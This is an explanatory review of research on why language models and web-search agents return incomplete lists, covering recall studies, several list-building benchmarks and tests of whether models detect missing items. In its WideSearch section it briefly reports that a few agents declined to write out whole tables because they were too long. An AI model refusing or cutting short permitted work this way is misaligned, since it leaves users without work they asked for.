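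Chen and colleagues first noticed the problem in a system they ran, in which ten language models wrote school test questions. A commercial automated grader scored 43,227 of the questions. A fill-in-the-blank question needs a key with every acceptable answer, or the test will mark some correct responses wrong. Among 2,586 open-format questions that failed, the grader attributed 316 failures to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. As the models reviewed their own keys over several rounds, the number of wrong answers fell and the number of missing answers rose, as one would expect if the review was better at deleting answers than at adding them.

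The exact ratio deserves little weight. When Chen and colleagues reran the grader, it repeated only a quarter of its "fail" verdicts on the open-format questions, and no person independently checked how it had sorted the errors. They treat the ratio as a sign of the direction of the errors, not as a measured rate.

An incomplete key can do further damage when developers use it to train another model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Chen and colleagues trained a 3B model this way to give one word for a definition, and rewarded it whenever the word appeared in the key. One set of runs used keys that the 14B model had written, which contained 51% of WordNet's answers, and the other used WordNet's own keys. Accuracy rose from 57% to 73% with the model-written keys and to 91% with the WordNet keys, a difference of 18.5 percentage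 points.

This overstates the harm done by incomplete keys, for two reasons. WordNet supplied the rewards in one set of runs and then graded both sets, which gave the first set an advantage. The model-written keys also contained many wrong words, which seem to have done more harm than the missing ones. Before training, the key would have failed to reward only 11% of the model's correct answers, but 26% of the answers it rewarded were wrong.

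A second experiment avoided the problem with WordNet by using number rules, such as "between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or by 5", for which the reference list is exact. The 14B model's keys were much better here and contained 93% of the correct numbers and almost no wrong ones. Training on them gave 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the exact keys. Accuracy was lower with the model's keys in all six pairs of runs, although in one pair the difference was only 0.1 points. The overall loss of 1.9 points is the more trustworthy of the two estimates, but it applies to an easy task with nearly complete keys.

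### Are the missing facts unknown or unrecalled?

Most people who ask for a list don't supply the candidates, so an item may be missing because the model never learned it or because it failed to recall it. More searching or more training data would help in the first case, and a better prompt or more reasoning might help in the second.

Chen and colleagues had little success using repetition and self-checking to recover what a model knows. They collected ten varied answers to each question, merged them, and had the same model judge every candidate. The merged answers contained at most 55% of the correct members. The model also judged its own near misses poorly, so the filtered lists were no better overall than a single answer. The theory had suggested this result for members that a model never learned, but members that it learned and hardly ever recalled would produce the same result.

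In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test that distinguishes facts a model never stored ("empty shelves") from facts it stored but fails to reach ("lost keys"). Their question set, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and they collected about four million answers from 13 models.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers show it the article up to just before the fact appears and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. For example, an article about the band Oasis might stop at "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at". The model counts as having stored the fact if it supplies "the Boardwalk club" in more than half of its attempts. To test recall, the researchers remove the article and ask four questions, two in the same direction as the article ("Where did Oasis play their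 first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). The model counts as knowing the fact if it answers each of the four correctly more than half of the time.

| Share of all facts | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stored and recalled directly | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Stored and recalled only with reasoning | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Stored but not recalled | 12.2% | 10.9% |
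| Total stored | 95.3% | 98.0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts, but without reasoning GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of them and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of your tongue and remembering it after a little effort.

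They found that in the strongest models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. If the same is true of lists, a model is most likely to omit the little-known members of a category, even when it has learned them. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but equally well on both when given four options to choose from. This resembles the gap between listing a category's members and judging whether a given item belongs. A model may fail to produce "Oasis" when given only the name of the club, but still pick out the band when it is one of the options.

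Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the study defines them. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, with a whole article as the prompt, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four recall questions. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are very likely to include in their training data, whereas a list of plumbers in a small town would include many names that no model has stored. Each question has a single answer, so the study doesn't measure how much a model knows but leaves out when it gives an incomplete list.

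Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested recall of the shortest possible list, one with two items. They searched web text for facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and confirmed that independent sources supported both versions. The resulting set, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions. They instructed models to state all the values they recalled if reputable sources differed, so giving only one version was not a reasonable reading of the request.

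The best of 32 models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions. It gave only one on 45.3% and failed completely on 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each gave both accounts on about half of the questions. All three models would have scored nearly full marks on a conventional test that accepts one correct answer.

Scale improved the results but also produced more partial answers, which could mislead users. Between the 2B and 397B versions of Qwen3.5, the share of answers with both accounts rose from 1.7% to 32.3%, while the share with only one rose from 17.0% to 59.2%. Most of the larger model's gain came from half-answering questions that the smaller one had got wrong. Readers may notice a wrong date, but they have little reason to doubt a documented date when the other one is missing.

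Reasoning substantially raised the share of complete answers for some models, including by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. When asked when the abolitionist Frederick Douglass was born, the 2B model without reasoning answered 1818 and mentioned that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning, it left out 1817 and wrongly claimed that biographies and official records consistently confirm 1818.

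Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a large collection of web text supported each account. When the more common account had more support, models were more likely to recall something about the fact, but mostly just that account. They were more likely to give both accounts when the less common one had more support. An increase of one standard deviation in the less common account's support went with a 15-point rise in complete answers. The collection only stands in for the models' real training data, which developers seldom disclose, so this correlation may not be causal. It fits the finding that obscure facts are harder to recall.

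Different models missed different accounts. Picking the best of the 32 answers to each question would give complete answers to 81.2% of the questions. No model gave both accounts for the other 206, so consulting more models would help only up to a point.

ElephantBench scores are hard to interpret mainly because a model might leave out an account that it treats as mistaken. One question is how many votes a New Zealand marriage bill received at its first reading. Sources reported 78 and 80 because the tally was later corrected, and a well-informed person might sensibly give only the corrected figure. The scores therefore mix failures of recall with judgements about which sources to believe, and the best model's 52.4% may understate how often it could have produced both accounts. The 1,094 questions also overlap, since they come from 402 disagreements.

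Models also leave items out of longer lists of scientific facts. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about human genes. Three types of question have several correct answers: which proteins are related to a gene, what other names it has, and which tissues it is active in. Precision was almost always higher than recall, so the answers were generally shorter than the reference lists. The models' F1 scores depended mainly on how many of the correct answers they found, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 for recall and 0.69 to 0.86 for precision.

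Poor recall can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and many of the answers the model omitted were among the options. They suggest that models choose the answers they are confident about and leave out the rest. That would make sense if their training penalised wrong items more than missing ones, but the study doesn't test this explanation against the possibility that the models simply didn't know enough about the gene.

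They also tested whether summaries of relevant research papers would help the models answer questions about gene functions. With the summaries, recall fell slightly and unsupported answers increased, perhaps because the models copied striking phrases from the papers instead of using the standard database terms the question called for. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may use such material better.

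### How earlier answers affect the next one

Yan and Jia looked inside two small models and found that, to choose each new item in a list, the models first promote all the suitable answers and then suppress those they have already given. The details of this process suggest some ways an item could go missing.

In each layer of these models, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Suppose a user asks for three cities in China and the model has written "Beijing". In the middle layers, attention carries information about "China" to the position where the next word will go, and the feed-forward networks use it to raise the scores of Chinese cities, including Beijing. Near the last layer, attention uses the "Beijing" already in the list to lower that city's score, and the feed-forward networks lower it further.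 Shanghai then has the highest score, so the model writes it.

Yan and Jia checked this account by scrambling the models' internal signals for the country or for the earlier answers. They then restored the original signals one component at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. Restoring a signal where it mattered most raised the probability of the right answer by about 55 percentage points.

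Writing "Beijing" helps the model to recall Shanghai as well as preventing it from repeating Beijing. When Yan and Jia blocked attention to earlier answers, the feed-forward networks gave less support to answers that were still to come. The first few items might therefore steer a list towards similar ones, so that a list of museums that opens with art galleries is slow to reach the railway museum. Yan and Jia didn't test for that, and three items would be too few to show it.

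Suppression could also affect items the model has not yet listed. The models write names in pieces, and Yan and Jia tracked only the first piece of each answer. If a model lowers the score of "San" after writing "San Francisco", it might also become less likely to list San Diego and San Jose. This is speculation, because the study explains how models avoid repeating themselves in correct lists and left out every list that contained an error. Errors were common. The two models named three correct cities for about 70% of countries, but three correct songs or films for only 10% to 15% of artists and actors. Strict matching of titles and out-of-date reference lists account for some of those failures.

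### Items lost when a model re-orders a list

Models also drop items from lists that they only have to rearrange. For example, a search system may give a model 20 numbered documents to put in order of relevance, a method called listwise ranking, or an office worker may paste in 40 suppliers to sort by size. The model doesn't have to recall items or decide which ones belong, but it still has to write out the whole list one item at a time, and it can skip an item or stop early.

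In the experiment with 15 words, Chen and colleagues found that the 7B model included 38% of the qualifying words in a single answer produced with some randomness, the 14B model 59% and the 72B model 54%, even though the request contained all of those words. Merging 16 answers raised the figures to 71%, 80% and 84%. When the models judged the words one at a time, they identified at least 95% of the qualifying words.

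These figures are too pessimistic as a guide to re-ordering, since the models had to select words as well as copy them. The fixed form, in which the model had to mark every word true or false, is a closer parallel because a correct response repeats the entire list. The 3B and 14B models returned a readable form every time, and the 7B model did so for 88% of the lists. But a readable form can still lack a word, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They also didn't ask any model to rank the words. Their results show that a model can lose items from a list it has been given, but not how often this happens in document ranking, especially with current reasoning models.

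A re-ordered list is the only kind of list for which anyone can measure recall exactly, because the original is the reference list. A short program can compare the two and report what is missing. It should compare names or document numbers rather than totals, since a model that drops one supplier from a list of 40 and repeats another still returns 40 entries.

Ranking missing items correctly takes more work than detecting that they are missing. A program can add them to the end of the list, but that gives them the lowest ranks however relevant they are. If the most relevant of 20 documents is left out and the program adds it back in twentieth place, a system that passes on only the top ten will still discard it. The model has to rank the missing items itself, either by comparing each one with the others or by redoing the whole list.

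## Experiments with web search: how often agents find the whole set

An agent that searches the web can list members that its underlying model never learned, but it has to find them, keep track of them over many pages and decide when to stop looking. The agent can't confirm from the web that a list is complete. If several searches turn up no sixth university, there may not be one, or the agent may have looked in the wrong places. Most of the evidence on how often agents find the whole set comes from two collections of test questions, DeepSearchQA and WideSearch.

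### DeepSearchQA

Google released DeepSearchQA in December 2025, and Gupta and colleagues at Google published a paper on it the following month. DeepSearchQA has 900 questions across 17 fields. One question asks for every country that had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85% in the World Bank's 2023 data. Some questions have a single answer, so F1 on those can only be 0 or 1.

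Expert annotators wrote the questions and proposed the answers. When one of the three independent reviewers reached a different answer, the team corrected the reference list, overruled the reviewer or dropped the question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades each agent by comparing every item in the agent's answer with the reference list, so a different wording of the same name still counts.

The table gives the launch results for five systems, in per cent. The "some missing" column is what remains after the other three classes.

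| System | Complete | All correct items, plus wrong ones | Some missing | No correct items | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 66.5 |

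Google made both the questions and the top agent, and its subsidiary Kaggle ran the tests. However, the agent's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in complete answers is well within the margin of error.

The Google agent's average F1 is almost 16 points higher than its complete-answer rate. Complete answers count fully toward both measures and answers with no correct items add nothing to either, so the whole difference comes from the 24% of answers in between. Dividing the difference by that share gives those answers an average F1 of about 0.66. In 10.3% of all answers, the agent found every correct item but added at least one wrong one. In another 13.7%, it found only some of the correct items and may also have added wrong ones.

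Gupta and colleagues say that the missing items tend to be obscure members of the set. They can't confirm this from their four classes, which show only that something was missing, but it fits the finding that models without search recall obscure facts less often. They attribute the wrong additions to agents that don't recognise when a search is finished and move on to related topics, or that include doubtful candidates to be safe. In one of their illustrations, an agent is asked which US states border Maine and wrongly names Vermont as well as New Hampshire. The two faults are hard to fix together, since an agent that searches longer and accepts weaker candidates will find more obscure members but also add more wrong items.

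The choice of measure can change which system looks better. GPT-5 gave slightly more complete answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a difference that could be chance, but its average F1 was nearly four points lower. GPT-5's failures more often contained nothing correct, while Gemini's more often contained part of the list. Partial lists are more useful to someone who wants most of the items, but they are harder to recognize as failures.

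Google's agent solved more questions when given more attempts: 67.2% with one, 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. A question presumably counted as solved if any attempt produced a complete answer. If each attempt had failed on a random third of the questions, two attempts would have solved 89% and eight nearly all of them. The agent must therefore have kept failing on many of the same questions.

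Users can't get this gain just by running the agent eight times, because they would need the reference list to tell which answer is complete. Picking the longest answer favours padded ones. A majority vote removes an obscure member that only one attempt found, while merging all eight answers keeps that member but also keeps every wrong item. Any method that picks one of the eight answers can reach at most 85.7%, and picking at random should give about 67%.

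### WideSearch

In *WideSearch* (2025), Wong, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance tested agents on much larger sets. They wrote 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, based on real users' queries. Each task requires a table with one row for each member of a set and columns for facts about it. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025 with its date, tour, country, city and venue, and the reference table has 533 rows.

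An annotator built each reference table by searching the web. The team dropped tasks that a model could answer without searching, and tasks that the annotator finished in less than ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. In a study of 100 of the tasks, people spent an average of 2.3 hours on each and consulted 44 pages.

A table counts as complete only if every row and every cell matches the reference. Wong and colleagues also calculate F1 over rows and over single cells. OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a page of more recent results on the same tasks, gives an example of the cell score. The task was to make a "comprehensive, verified list" of the abortion clinics operating in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, with each one's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. Six clinics qualify. An agent limited to one search turn returned three and got the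 Saturday hours of one wrong. It filled 14 of its 15 cells correctly, so its precision was 93%. The reference table has 30 cells, so the agent's recall was 47% and its F1 was 62.2%. All three clinics it found are in the city of Fresno, and the three it missed are in Madera, Merced and Tulare. The agent may have searched for clinics only in the city.

At launch, the best system, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3 model, completed 5.1% of the tables, averaged over four runs. In the conference version published the following year, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported 7% for the best system. Scores for individual cells were much higher. A team of agents running Claude Sonnet 4 had the best cell F1, at 62.2%, but completed 3.6% of the tables.

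Long tables make complete answers rare even for a very accurate agent. The Taylor Swift table has 2,665 cells, so an agent with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each cell right would get the whole table right only 7% of the time.

People also found the tasks hard. Wong and colleagues gave ten people two tasks each, with unlimited time and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. They completed four of the 20 tables (20%), with a cell F1 of 82.4%. With so few tables, the true completion rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 42%. Wong and colleagues add that several people checking one another's work can reach nearly 100%, but this claim is partly circular, because annotators made the reference tables that way.

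The agents' main problem was leaving items out. Recall was well below precision in every subset of the tasks, and the team found likely reasons in the agents' transcripts. Some agents split a request into too few searches and never looked for part of the set. Others gave up after a search that returned little and answered with what they had. A few declined to write out the whole table because it was too long.

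Repetition helped with single cells more than with whole tables. When Wong and colleagues ran the model Kimi K2 128 times on each task and kept the best score, cell F1 came close to 80%, but the model still completed fewer than 20% of the tables.

### Scores since the launches

WideSearch scores have risen a lot since 2025. At the benchmark's launch, the best agents completed only about a quarter as many tables as a person working alone. In OpenRouter's runs from August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 22% of 100 tables with a cell F1 of 83.4%, and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol completed 21% with 84.0%. Both are close to the results for one person working alone, though the comparison is rough because the human sample was small.

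Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest complete-answer rate in OpenRouter's August runs of DeepSearchQA, at 77.0%, compared with 66.1% for the best system when the benchmark launched. These runs probably understate what agents can do, because the agents could read only search-engine excerpts, not full pages, and could not run code. Claude Opus 5 was also not the strongest model available, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it rates the company's Claude Fable 5 as more capable overall.

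Other published scores are much higher, but they probably use a different measure. In June, LLM Stats (2026), a site that collects test results, listed DeepSearchQA scores of 0.931 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.830 for Kimi K2.6, both reported by the models' developers. The first figure is probably an average F1, because that is what Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5. If so, the complete-answer rate can't be above 93.1%, but it could be well below OpenRouter's 77%. Researchers who train search agents often report F1 too. *FALCA* (2026), an October paper on one such training method, gives item F1 for the English half of WideSearch. Gains in F1 are real progress, but a user can't tell from them how often a list will have nothing missing.

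A model's score also depends on its search setup. At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 gave complete answers to only 24% of the DeepSearchQA questions, with an average F1 of 40%. Scores have risen since then, probably in large part because models have improved, but a more generous search setup can also double a model's complete-answer rate.

### What a larger search budget buys

OpenRouter tested this by keeping the model and search provider fixed and changing only the maximum number of search turns. The table shows complete-answer rates on DeepSearchQA for four combinations.

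| Model | Search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per question at 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% | $3.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 38.9% | 64.7% | 76.5% | $1.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 45.0% | 67.0% | 75.0% | $0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Perplexity | 38.0% | 60.0% | 73.0% | $0.10 |

One turn is often not enough to answer a question that combines several sources. For example, the agent that named only Harvard and Yale never ran a separate search for one of the three rankings it needed.

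Each extra complete answer costs more as the turn budget grows. Going from one turn to five raised the cost of Claude Opus 5 with Parallel from $0.12 to $0.74 a question, or about $2.70 for each extra complete answer. Going from five turns to 25 raised it to $3.32 a question, or about $13.60 for each extra complete answer. The choice of model affected cost more than quality. GPT-5.6 Luna came within four points of the best result at about 3% of the cost.

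These comparisons are imprecise. The 77.0% result is based on 745 of the 900 questions, and several other runs used only 100, so some of the difference between two rows may come from the questions. OpenRouter gives a 95% confidence range of 73.9% to 79.9% for the top result, which includes the next two results in the table. OpenRouter also sells access to the models, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. There is still little reason to doubt the effect of the budget, because the rate rose by at least 30 percentage points in all four rows.

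Extra turns helped less on WideSearch. With Perplexity, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 13% of the tables at one turn, 18% at five and 21% at 25, according to OpenRouter, and its cell F1 rose from 79.8% to 84.0%. A larger table gives the agent more chances to make a mistake that further searching doesn't correct. Limiting the agent to excerpts may also hurt more here, because a search excerpt is unlikely to contain every cell of a long table.

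### Finding the members and filling in the facts

A single wrong detail, such as a phone number, fails a table in WideSearch, so the success rate doesn't show how often an agent finds every member. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) measures missing rows and wrong details separately. It tested 20 models on 228 tables about Korean subjects such as elections, dynasties and sports seasons. One score measures only whether the right rows are present, and another counts a row as correct only if every cell in it is right.

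The strongest models found most of the rows. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest F1 for membership, at 94.6%. GPT-5.5 had 92.8%, but its F1 for fully correct rows was only 53.7%, and it completed 19.3% of the tables. In a separate rerun of three models, precision and recall for membership were about equal, so agents added wrong members about as often as they missed right ones. This differed from the original WideSearch tests, where precision and recall were not so close.

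These membership scores don't mean complete lists were common. Jeong counts a set as essentially correct if its membership F1 is at least 0.9, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level on 82% of the tables. But a list that names 17 of 20 members and nothing else has an F1 of 0.92, so it passes with three members missing.

The sets may also be easier than most. An AI agent built each reference table, and Jeong kept a table only if a second agent, given only the question, produced nearly the same set. This check removes ambiguous questions, but also sets that agents have trouble finding. Of the 45 hardest tables, 30 concern sports seasons, whose teams or players are usually listed together in official records. That may be why larger sets were no harder than smaller ones in this study. A category with no official list, such as the independent bookshops in a city, would probably be harder.

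Fluency in the local language didn't make up for weaker searching. Three models built for Korean had membership scores between 44% and 72%, well below those of the best general models. The lowest-scoring model lost points partly because it often returned its findings as prose instead of a table, which the grader counted as a failure.

More searching made results more complete in OpenRouter's tests, which varied the budget for the same model. Jeong concludes that more searching "does not buy completeness", because the model that searched most, Qwen3.6, had nearly the lowest score for correct rows. This is weaker evidence because it compares different models, and Qwen3.6 returned a readable table for only 39% of the tasks.

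### Lists drawn from thousands of records

Some lists exist only as facts scattered across a large collection of documents. *QO-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can assemble such lists, using 785 questions about company events reported in 22,984 news articles. One question asks which firms announced that they were buying another company in both 2012 and 2022. No article gives the answer, so a system has to find the buyers for each year and identify the firms that appear in both years. The collection is fixed, so the test doesn't involve searching the live web.

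The most common approach fetches the passages that most resemble the question and has a model answer from them. Its average recall was 25.2%. It retrieved only about a third of the relevant articles, partly because it gives the model a fixed number of passages. If the answer involves more events than those passages contain, the list can't be complete. Letting the model search several times retrieved slightly more relevant articles but didn't raise recall.

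Recall was higher, at 37.9%, when a system first extracted the events into a database and then turned each question into a database query. This helped most with questions about the overlap between two sets, where recall reached 50.9%, compared with 6.0% for fetching passages. The method failed completely on some other types of question, such as matching a deal's announcement to its completion, because the extraction step had rarely recorded what connects the two.

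Zhang, Yang and colleagues also gave a model all the articles needed for each answer, so it didn't need to search. Recall rose only to 52.2%. Recall on the overlap questions was 3.9%, because the model returned an empty list for 83 of 91 of them. Two other models did no better on these questions. A user with many documents may therefore get a fuller list by having a model extract the facts into a table and then filtering the table with a program.

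### Dividing the search and keeping a table

Developers have tried to reduce omissions by splitting a search among several agents. In the WideSearch tests, a lead agent divided the request into parts, gave each part to another agent and combined the results. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised cell F1 from 57.9% to 62.2% and the share of complete tables from 2.3% to 3.6%. But the group of agents also ran more than three times as many searches as the single agent, so part of the gain may come from the extra searching.

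Anthropic found a similar benefit on BrowseComp, a test in which each question has one hard-to-find answer. A team of ten Claude Opus 5 agents scored 93.6%, about three points more than the best single agent, and worked nearly six times as fast as a single agent with a large budget. The result may not carry over to lists, because finding one fact is a different task from finding every member of a set.

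A second design, described in *Table-as-Search* (Lan, Henry and colleagues, 2026), gives the agents a shared table. It keeps findings in a database instead of in the model's running text, where details can get lost as the text grows. Each row holds a candidate, and the columns hold the conditions it must meet and the facts the user wants. A planning agent sends other agents to look for more candidates or fill empty cells until it judges that the table is finished.

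Lan and colleagues compared three designs on WideSearch, all using Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning mode off.

| Design | F1 for finding members | Cell F1 | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 61.3% | 48.6% | 2.2% |
| Team of agents | 68.0% | 56.6% | 3.2% |
| Team with a shared table | 74.7% | 60.5% | 3.5% |

Adding the table and adding the team each improved the search for members by 6.7 points. Recall rose without a loss of precision. The share of complete tables rose by only 0.3 points, which is less than one table in 200.

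*SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared record of failed searches, so that agents don't repeat them, and a map of the cells that are still empty. As soon as an agent finishes one task, the system gives it another gap to fill. The system scored a cell F1 of 80.3% on WideSearch. On a second benchmark, GISA, its F1 for finding sets was 76.5%, 13.4 points above the strongest rival tested.

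However, the map can't show members that no agent has found, because they have no row in the table. It can only show which details are missing for known members, such as a phone number. SearchOS measures progress as the share of known cells that agents have filled, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure whether the set is complete. In the Fresno example, an agent that found only three of the six clinics and filled in all their details would have 100% coverage.

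### Errors in the reference lists

All of these scores depend on reference lists that people or models compiled, and those lists can also be incomplete. Suppose a set has ten members but the annotator found only nine. An agent that names all ten gets an F1 of 0.95 and fails the all-or-nothing test, because the grader counts the tenth as a wrong addition. An agent that misses the same member as the annotator but names the other nine gets full marks. This could easily happen if both relied on the same popular web page.

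As agents improve, errors in the reference lists can account for a larger share of their failures. If, hypothetically, 5% of DeepSearchQA's reference lists were wrong, an agent that always gave the true answer would score about 95%. For an agent that scored 77%, those errors could account for up to about a fifth of its failures. A small difference in score between two strong systems may therefore be weak evidence of which one finds more complete lists.

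Correct lists can also go out of date. The DeepSearchQA questions refer to fixed dates and sources, but Gupta and colleagues note that a website may later change or remove the data, so the lists need regular review. Because the questions are published, models may also learn the answers during training. OpenRouter warns that this can inflate scores over time, although it should affect comparisons between search budgets less, since those use the same model.

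WideSearch's quality checks deal mainly with grading. Wong and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with human experts on about 98% of judgements. But both used the same reference tables, so an item missing from a table would have misled them equally. In *QO-BENCH*, experts checked 221 of the links between events and news articles and confirmed 94.1% of them. This tests whether the recorded events are real but doesn't check for missing ones. Omissions affect *QO-BENCH*'s scores less than WideSearch's, because Zhang, Yang and colleagues measure only recall, so a system loses no points for naming an event that their records lack.

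## Tests of whether models notice and report what is missing

An incomplete list does less harm if it comes with a note of what is missing, but models often omit the note. A model may fail to detect the gap, misjudge its size, or identify what is missing without reporting it. In the QS case, a model that never produced Stanford as a candidate had nothing to report. A model that treated Harvard and Yale as nearly the whole set would have had little reason to warn the user. A model that detected that it had never found the US top ten could have told the user. These failures have different remedies, so it matters which one a study tests.

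### Detecting a gap

In the easiest version of the problem, models compare two texts they are given, so they need no outside knowledge. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked them to write out the deleted lines. The documents were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). For the poems, they told the models that a student had recited a poem and wanted to know which lines were missing.

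The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for some of the models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Fu and colleagues also tested three models on poems with lines from Harry Potter added instead of lines deleted. All three scored about 99.5%, compared with 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on the poems with deletions. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment on answer keys, where models caught planted wrong words far more often than they restored deleted ones. But the poem results exaggerate the difference, because a sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a nineteenth-century poem even to a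 reader who has never seen the original.

The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on information from other positions in the text, can pick out an added line but has nothing in the copy to pick out when a line is deleted. To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted one. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person comparing two long poems just as much.

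Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that deleting a larger share of lines produces runs of consecutive missing lines, which a model can copy out together. The scoring may also contribute, since a model that finds the only missing line but wrongly reports another has a precision of 50%. If the pattern also applies to lists, models are most likely to overlook gaps in lists that are nearly complete.

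The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones very probably do better. Reasoning helped a little, raising the average score by 7.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the two models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens per question to compare texts that together averaged 5,000. An agent that can run code could find every deleted line with a short program, without reading the texts. Fu and colleagues warn that even a model that solved their test might not notice subtler absences, such as missing evidence. When someone asks for a list of a city's museums, the model also has to notice what is missing without an original list to compare against.

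### Judging how much is missing

An agent that can't name what it has missed might still be able to estimate roughly how much it has missed, which would help a user decide whether to continue the search. Measuring this requires topics whose full contents are already written down. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research, and divided the sections of each document into passages, on average about 46 per article and 103 per survey. The agent saw only the document's opening summary and had to find the rest by querying a search tool. Completeness is the share of passages the agent had retrieved by the end, which is equivalent to recall with passages in place of list members.

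The best agent on Wikipedia, running OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b, retrieved 42.5% of the passages, and the best on the surveys, running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, retrieved 29.2%. Results depended more on the document than on the model. GPT-oss-20b found 68% of the passages in articles about cars but 18% of those in biomedical articles. Qwen3-235B did unusually badly on Chinese history because a content filter in Alibaba's cloud service interfered, which a user would have no way to guess.

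The search tool accounts for some of the shortfall. It returned only passages whose similarity in meaning to the query met a cut-off of 0.65. One well-aimed query about the acceleration and weight of the Maserati MC12 scored 0.697 against the most relevant passage, so a cut-off of 0.70 would have returned nothing. The percentages therefore don't transfer to ordinary web searches, though the comparisons between conditions are still informative. Qwen3-235B's completeness rose from 41.0% to 57.6% when it could see the article's outline with every unretrieved passage marked as missing, which is similar to the effect of the markers in the poems.

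Kim and colleagues then tested whether models could judge completeness by showing each model the same partial sets of passages and asking what share of the document each set contained. They scored the estimates with *R*², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average share, and negative for worse ones. Four of the six models had negative scores on both collections. GPT-oss-120b did best, with 0.43 on Wikipedia. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −1.55, so its squared errors totaled about two and a half times those from always guessing the average.

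Gemini 2.0 Flash often judged a set nearly complete when most of the document was missing, while GPT-4o-mini rarely did so even when almost every passage was there. All six models overestimated how complete the set was when they had almost none of the passages. A person who had read ten passages about a car couldn't easily tell whether the article had two more or forty. A model asked for a list of unknown length is in much the same position.

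Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn poor estimates into reliable ranges. The researcher takes a set of cases in which the true share is known, records how far each estimate was from the truth, and sorts these errors by size. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The range for a new case is the model's estimate plus or minus this margin. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the range contains the true share at least 90% of the time, even if the model's estimates are bad, though bad estimates make the range wider.

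In practice, the ranges were very wide. GPT-oss-120b had the smallest margin on Wikipedia, at 0.38, so an estimate of 60% becomes a range from 22% to 98%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a margin of 0.74, so its estimate of 50% becomes a range that covers everything from 0% to 100%.

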